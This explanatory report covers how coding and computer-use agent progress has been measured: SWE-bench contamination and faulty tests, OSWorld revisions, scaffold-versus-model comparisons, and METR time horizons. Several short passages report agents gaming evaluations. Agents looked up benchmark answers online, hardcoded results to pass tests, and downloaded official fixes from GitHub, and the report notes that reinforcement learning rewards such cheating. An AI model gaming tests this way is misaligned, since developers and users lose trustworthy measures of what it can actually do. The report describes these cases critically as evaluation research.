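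Coding and computer-use scores rose at about the same rate, 2.8 percentage points a month. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 62 points in 22 months, and OSWorld scores by 73 points in 26 months. But computer use started from a lower score and was still well behind in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62% of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's best computer-use agent finished 38% of OSWorld.

The gap is wider than these percentages show, because the tasks also differ in length. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench for OpenAI estimated that 39% of the Verified tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 9% would take more than an hour. In early 2025, agents could fix most bugs of that size but failed at most desktop chores that take a person two minutes.

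They were slow at those chores too. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, June 2025) found that computer-use agents could spend tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes, and that most of the delay came from the model planning and reviewing its own steps. A programmer can leave a coding agent to work for half an hour, but few people would wait that long for an agent to change a setting.

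By June 2026, the best agents scored above the 72% that humans scored on OSWorld, although the humans took the original version of the test and the agents took a repaired one.

These gains count against the sceptics' argument that errors pile up until a long run is bound to fail. On two of their benchmarks, which involve scientific programming and reproducing published research, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent went on to succeed, so a single error was no longer fatal. On the three benchmarks whose records they analysed closely, agents that corrected a mistake midway were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed as those that did not. This does not prove that correcting mistakes caused the success, because easier tasks may leave more room for correction.

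### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A high score on SWE-bench Verified partly reflects memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common fault was a test that requires a detail missing from the bug report. One report describes a program that draws diagrams of code but ignores certain labels in that code. The hidden tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the report doesn't mention, so a working repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the report does not request.

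Faults like these should lower scores. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it failed only 22 or 23 tasks. If the tests had not changed, it must have passed at least about 60 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

A strong model might guess some of the missing details from the style of the surrounding code. It might also have seen the answers in training, because the projects in SWE-bench are public and AI developers train models on public code. Researchers call this problem contamination. To check for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the wording of some reports. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the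 reference number of the username task, supplied the report and the exact repair, including the line numbers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the bug report did not mention, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes.

The examples prove that models had been trained on some answers, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. Contamination cannot explain the whole rise. SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, had fewer and milder signs of it, and no model could recite a complete repair. Scores there still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

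Web and desktop tests have faulty scoring too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, using two language models and two groups of people as judges. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, including 5 of 23 for WebArena and 10 of 57 for OSWorld. WebArena had failed an agent that correctly listed the book recommendations. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a simulated computer that has no battery.

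The samples for individual benchmarks are small. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so they could not find undeserved passes.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also find the answer while the test is under way. Kapoor and colleagues recorded eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, found the official answers in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In the programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, instead of computing them. Sometimes the people running the test were at fault. One benchmark's official scaffold for a simulated airline help desk included real test questions among its worked examples, which made the results useless. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

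A table of scores does not distinguish this kind of success from the real kind. It is also a small example of a problem Bengio and colleagues warned about in 2023, in which a system does well on a measurable stand-in for a goal without doing what its developers intended. Eight cases are few among the 21,730 runs Kapoor and colleagues made, but they searched the records of only some benchmarks.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences in harm. An agent that gives up on a flight booking gets zero, and so does one that pays with the wrong credit card, which Kapoor and colleagues saw happen. The second failure is far worse for the customer. Someone who wants to know whether agents are safe to leave alone needs records of what they did, not just their success rates.

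A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mostly reflect luck and faulty tasks. As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so faulty ones account for a growing share of their failures. OpenAI began its audit because the record on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company could not tell whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

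### Repairs and replacements in 2025 and 2026

XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, corrected more than 300 problems in the benchmark, including tasks that had broken because websites changed, and reissued it as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Kapoor and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which was that readers often could not tell whether a better score came from the model or from the scaffold, the software around it. Before their project, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the same models in the same scaffold. The team published its test software and all the agents' records so that others could check them.

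OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder noted that this might benefit the company, since contaminated tests can make rival models look better, but OpenAI's evidence showed contamination in its own model too. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human reviewers found them in 34.1%, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests reject good repairs and others accept incomplete ones, so the 80.3% could be too low or too high. The company now wants experienced programmers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models, because bug reports and fixes from real projects were not written for that purpose.

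For computer use, the replacement is much harder. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), released by XLANG Lab in June, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original benchmark's tasks. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the correct amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank's website. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent has to do. The documents also contain a contradiction that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model with limited knowledge of the case plays the user.

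Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, had the best result at launch, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

Clicking and typing were no longer the main difficulty. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents forgot stated requirements, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. AutoGPT had most of the same weaknesses, but it lost track of its task after a few web searches, while the agents of 2026 got halfway through an hour and a half of office work before these weaknesses caused trouble.

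Scores on the new test soon rose as well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6%, with a simulated time of about 40 minutes a task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does not give a strict score alongside the 72.6%, but Yutori, which sells a competing agent, lists the same number as a partial score in its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. The 72.6% therefore does not mean that Astra finishes nearly three quarters of the tasks.

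The highest strict score listed by Steel, a company that tracks such results, is 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1. That would be double the June record within about three months, though Anthropic's run used modified tasks and grading. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, charts only strict scores. Strict scores are the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job, because an expense claim with one wrong figure is sent back. Partial scores are more useful for seeing how far agents get before they fail.

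Newer coding tests also measure more than whether a program runs. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept the agent's changes. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, cites Anthropic's figures of 9 November, which put Fable 5.2 at 49.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 at 45.5%. Anthropic tested its own models, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but a company has little reason to understate them. About half the time, agents that can pass nearly every test in SWE-bench Verified still produce work that a maintainer would reject.

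## Comparisons of models and scaffolds that show why agents began to work

By LeCun's arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of jobs that need 100 correct steps in a row (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%. Between 2023 and 2025, such gains in per-step accuracy might have come from the language model or from the scaffold around it. Developers usually changed both, so a rising benchmark score doesn't show which one was responsible. To find out, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other.

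### How errors compound, and how repair changes the sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can finish. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error makes the whole task fail, an agent can complete tasks of up to ln *s* / ln *p* steps with a success rate of at least *s*. For a success rate of 80%, that is 22 steps at 99% reliability per step and 223 steps at 99.9%. A test of short questions would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent can now do tasks ten times as long.

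An agent that errs on 1% of steps and can't repair its mistakes has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance rises to 90%. At the same rate of repair, an agent that errs on 5% of steps would finish about 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% without repairs. In practice, repairs take extra steps, and some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone. Programming mistakes are unusually easy to repair, because a failed test reveals the mistake and the agent can restore the old file.

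Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

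The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong, and this was true of larger models too. One plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text will follow a history of mistakes with more mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

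Adding up numbers is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in household games, web shopping and GAIA's look-up questions. The effect may help explain AutoGPT's loops, since the scaffold kept feeding the model's earlier failures back into the prompt.

### What a better scaffold added in 2024

The best early evidence that scaffolds matter comes from *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a Princeton study that kept the model fixed and changed its tools. The team started with the shell, the text window in which programmers type commands. Programmers use special editors because the shell is poorly suited to editing code, and the team reasoned that a language model might need an editor of its own.

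SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. One command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns a request to be more specific. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five results to a single line each, to save space in the prompt.

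The team tested the scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 of the simpler SWE-bench tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of them with a plain shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The team then removed or altered one feature of SWE-agent at a time.

| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete version | 18.0% |
| Syntax check removed | 15.0% |
| Edit command removed | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
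| Search commands removed | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The edit command clearly mattered. The one-by-one search, modelled on search in human editors, appeared to do worse than no search tool, because the model looked at every match until it ran out of budget or context space.

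The syntax check shows how a scaffold can help an agent repair errors. More than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Part of that drop must be because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place, but it also fits the finding that one error makes further errors more likely.

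METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, compared the effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold. In March 2024, it published results on 195 tasks, including web research, programming and server repairs (METR, 2024). In the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, which had learned only from text, succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions, succeeded at 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on the scaffold. It added tools for editing and browsing, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, could pick the best. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

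METR also tested an August 2023 release of AutoGPT on these tasks. It did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, even though the basic scaffold had only a short prompt and two tools for running commands and code. AutoGPT's extra components therefore probably hurt its performance.

These results somewhat exaggerate the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The tasks were also chosen to be within reach of GPT-4 agents.

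### The hundred-line loop with newer models

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team, which had also built SWE-agent, released a simpler successor, mini-SWE-agent. It has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a shell. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and this repeats until the model submits its work. It has no special editor, memory database or separate planner. Mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 tasks.

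GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell about a year earlier. The 54-point gap is only a rough guide because the two sets of tasks differ, but a scaffold much simpler than SWE-agent was now doing far better than SWE-agent had.

The team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and so does the testing company Vals AI. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of results last updated in September 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54.4% of the tasks with this loop and its single tool, GPT-5 solved 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 88.6% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. Vals AI also ran a few models in commercial scaffolds, which did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the plain loop and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the loop and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

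Agents can still find leaked answers when researchers hold the scaffold fixed. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

In February, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, products that large teams have tuned for their companies' own models, outperform other scaffolds. It measured the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

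To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The products were at some disadvantage because people usually correct them as they work, while METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering the user further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed.

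Liu and Han asked whether changing the scaffold (or "harness") matters more than running the same agent again. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold, while the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 to 15. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, where solve rates in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

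There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode on the easier tasks, apparently because OpenCode does not continue a reply cut off at the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard ones. A scaffold can therefore make a large difference for one model without being better in general.

Two other comparisons also found larger differences between models than between scaffolds. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found gaps of up to 12.7 points between models on 65 tasks about making software faster, and no significant gap between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers 642 tasks, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the choice among three models for 2.7%, and the choice among three scaffolds for 0.3%.

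Scaffolds affect cost much more clearly than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that when the same model ran in different scaffolds, success differed by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. That gap could decide which product is worth paying for.

### How the models changed

Until about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by training them on more text. The model predicts the next token at each position in a document, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the amount of this training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

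A model trained on text learns a lot about programming but little about how to act. Published fixes seldom include the failed attempts that came before them. The model also trains only on text that somebody else wrote, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers had identified a version of this problem by 2015 and had proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy.

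Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives the model that practice. The developer collects problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics questions with known answers or bugs with tests. Suppose a model tries to fix one bug sixteen times and four of the attempts pass the tests. Training then makes the choices in those four attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution. An attempt that goes wrong halfway but recovers still counts as a success, so the model can learn to check its work and change course.

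The method uses a lot of computing power because a long attempt yields only one verdict, whereas training on ordinary text provides a correction at every token. It also rewards anything that passes the check, including cheating.

Reinforcement learning was an old method, and OpenAI had used a form of it, based on human ratings, to make ChatGPT helpful. The range of tasks then widened. *the paradigm* (2025), a blog essay from March, reports that the leading laboratories had begun within the previous year to train models this way on difficult mathematics and working code, instead of on one narrow skill. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the method the major new stage of training in 2025, in a review quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that models trained this way learn on their own to break problems into smaller steps and to go back over their work.

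The first widely available result was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned only from text, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

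Reasoning helps with long sequences of steps as well as with hard problems. In their adding-up task, Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek's V3 model, answering directly, managed at most six words. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Adding up a list is much simpler than completing a real project, so these figures don't show how many actions an agent can take.

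Context windows grew earlier, from the basic GPT-4's 8,000 tokens to 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and 200,000 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. An agent could now keep a whole working session in its prompt instead of relying on a database, as AutoGPT did, to find the right memory. Longer contexts were probably necessary, since Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found 8,000 tokens too few for their agent. But they were clearly not enough, because GPT-4 Turbo, with sixteen times as much room, still failed at more than four fifths of the tasks and did no better when its prompt included all its earlier results.

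Developers also trained models to use tools. AutoGPT explained its command format in the prompt, with no guarantee that the model would follow it. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of its models trained to produce commands in a standard format that software could read reliably. In later training, models practised using tools by running commands, reading error messages and trying again. The benefit can depend on the particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when used with another.

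It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because most new models combined several changes and developers rarely publish results for the same model with one of them left out.

### The products of 2024 and 2025

| Date | Product | What it did at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | Worked on programming tasks with its own shell, editor and web browser |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use for Claude (Anthropic) | Let developers have Claude operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
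| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Used websites on behalf of subscribers |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Read, edited and ran code from a programmer's command line |
| 16 April and 16 May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | Worked first as a command-line tool, then also on OpenAI's servers, where it could do several tasks at once |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Combined Operator's use of websites with research and a shell |

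Cognition announced that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, several times the previous record. Within a few weeks SWE-agent, which was free, solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. Two quite different scaffolds had reached about the same level with the models of early 2024.

The later products in the table all came from companies that train their own models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the models behind Operator and Codex for the tasks those products perform. Anthropic released Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode. METR reported that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common enough by the end of 2025 to make it harder to recruit programmers for a study in which they had to do some of their work without AI.

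Computer use took longer to become useful. In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues judged that models could not yet understand a screen well enough to operate graphical programs directly. Software for clicking and typing already existed, so the limitation was the model. Office work is also harder to check automatically than code, which makes it harder to train models on it and harder for agents to correct mistakes as they work.

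### How much of AutoGPT's idea was right

The main evidence for the view that AutoGPT was a good idea with too weak a model is mini-SWE-agent. Its loop is simpler than AutoGPT's, yet with the models of 2025 and 2026 it solves most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, by contrast, improving the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite only from 11% to 18%, and no scaffold of that time made GPT-4 reliable.

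There is also good evidence for the view that tools mattered as much as models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* argued that prompts, tools and scaffolds could add a lot to a finished model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a bigger difference than many new models make. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that they gave the model between zero and 35 tools. Some let the model decide what to do next, while others left this to the user or to fixed rules. Such choices affect which mistakes the model can make and whether it detects them.

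But large gaps between scaffolds sometimes reflect a broken connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A model that cannot see its results or submit its work will fail however good it is. The recent comparisons suggest that once a scaffold handles these basics, refining it further adds little to the success rate, at least in coding.

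The gap has also narrowed as models improved. A special editor helped GPT-4 Turbo, which often made editing errors, but newer models edit files competently with ordinary shell commands. Models now learn in training some of what engineers once built into scaffolds. AutoGPT's prompt included instructions to plan, self-criticise and consider the next step, and reasoning models do much of this without such instructions.

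The better model was therefore the main reason coding agents began to work, though they also needed decent tools. But calling GPT-4 "too weak" needs qualification. METR's sixfold improvement in GPT-4 came from training after the model had learned from text, and Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that such training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. If so, GPT-4 may have known enough to do more than it did in AutoGPT but lacked practice at acting. The 2023 enthusiasts were right about the loop, but they expected a prompt to be enough, and the model turned out to need more training.

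## How the length of tasks that agents can finish has been measured

Percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit. Claude Opus 4.8 solved most of SWE-bench Verified but only a fifth of OSWORLD 2.0, and a manager could not tell from either score how big a job to give it. METR, the non-profit that compared models and scaffolds in 2024, proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, on this measure, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

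### The tasks and the people who timed them

The first version of METR's measurement used 170 tasks. Ninety-seven were software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems that take a person eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps of a programmer's work, lasting 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote these single-step tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

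| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster |

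METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed their attempts at the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. It discarded the failed attempts. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no human timings and relied on its researchers' estimates.

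An agent then attempts each task several times. The original paper used about eight attempts per task, and METR's current procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. A program scores every run. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance, so each run counts as a success or a failure. Software and reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the reviewers correct those scores.

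### From success rates to a horizon

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

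Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a sixteenfold drop. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling halves the odds, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.69. The odds are even after two doublings, so the agent's 50% horizon is one hour.

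| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so METR uses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no single kind of problem dominates. To see how much chance could have affected the result, it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time. The middle 95% of these results form the interval around each estimate.

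The invented agent closely resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's March 2025 results. That model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

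The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has such an agent retry a failed task may therefore get another failure.

"Human time" means how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an agent with a five-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an experienced insider between 17 minutes and an hour.

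Many users need agents to succeed much more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### The seven-month doubling, and a faster one

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, the points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The paper's later version, which includes OpenAI's o3, puts the doubling time at 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

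The researchers were more confident in this rate than in any single horizon. Tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for agents, so a test that happens to include easy ones will raise every model's measured horizon but barely change the slope of the trend. An exponential fitted the data much better than either straight-line growth or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity.

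To see what had improved, the team read a sample of failed runs. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failed runs, the same habit that had made AutoGPT notorious. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with GPT-4's 8, but its failures were on harder tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced its test with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. On the new test, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, compared with 165 days on the old one. Counting only models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 remained about seven months, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

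Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and doubling every 4.3 months multiplies it by about 7.

| Model | Released | Original test: 50% horizon (95% interval) | Later test: 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
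| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | about a work week (November 2026 test) |

The growth looked faster because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on which tasks are used, and the drop from seven months to 4.3 reflects a different measurement period, different tasks and probably a real acceleration. METR also found shorter doubling times for recent models on the old tasks, which is some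 evidence that the acceleration is real.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best agents could complete most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 had increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but people had been timed completing only five of these, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

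Such a test could establish little about Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cited METR's estimate of about 12 hours but warned against taking it literally, since the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would be no improvement on Opus 4.5, and the upper end would be more than a working week. METR had first estimated about 14.5 hours, but corrected this in March after finding a mistake in the settings of its curve fit.

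The individual results were more informative than the horizon. The test had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. An agent that can solve about three quarters of the longest tasks produces few of the failures needed to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Readers could no longer use the chart to tell very capable models apart.

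METR published a new version on 20 November, with more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warns that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

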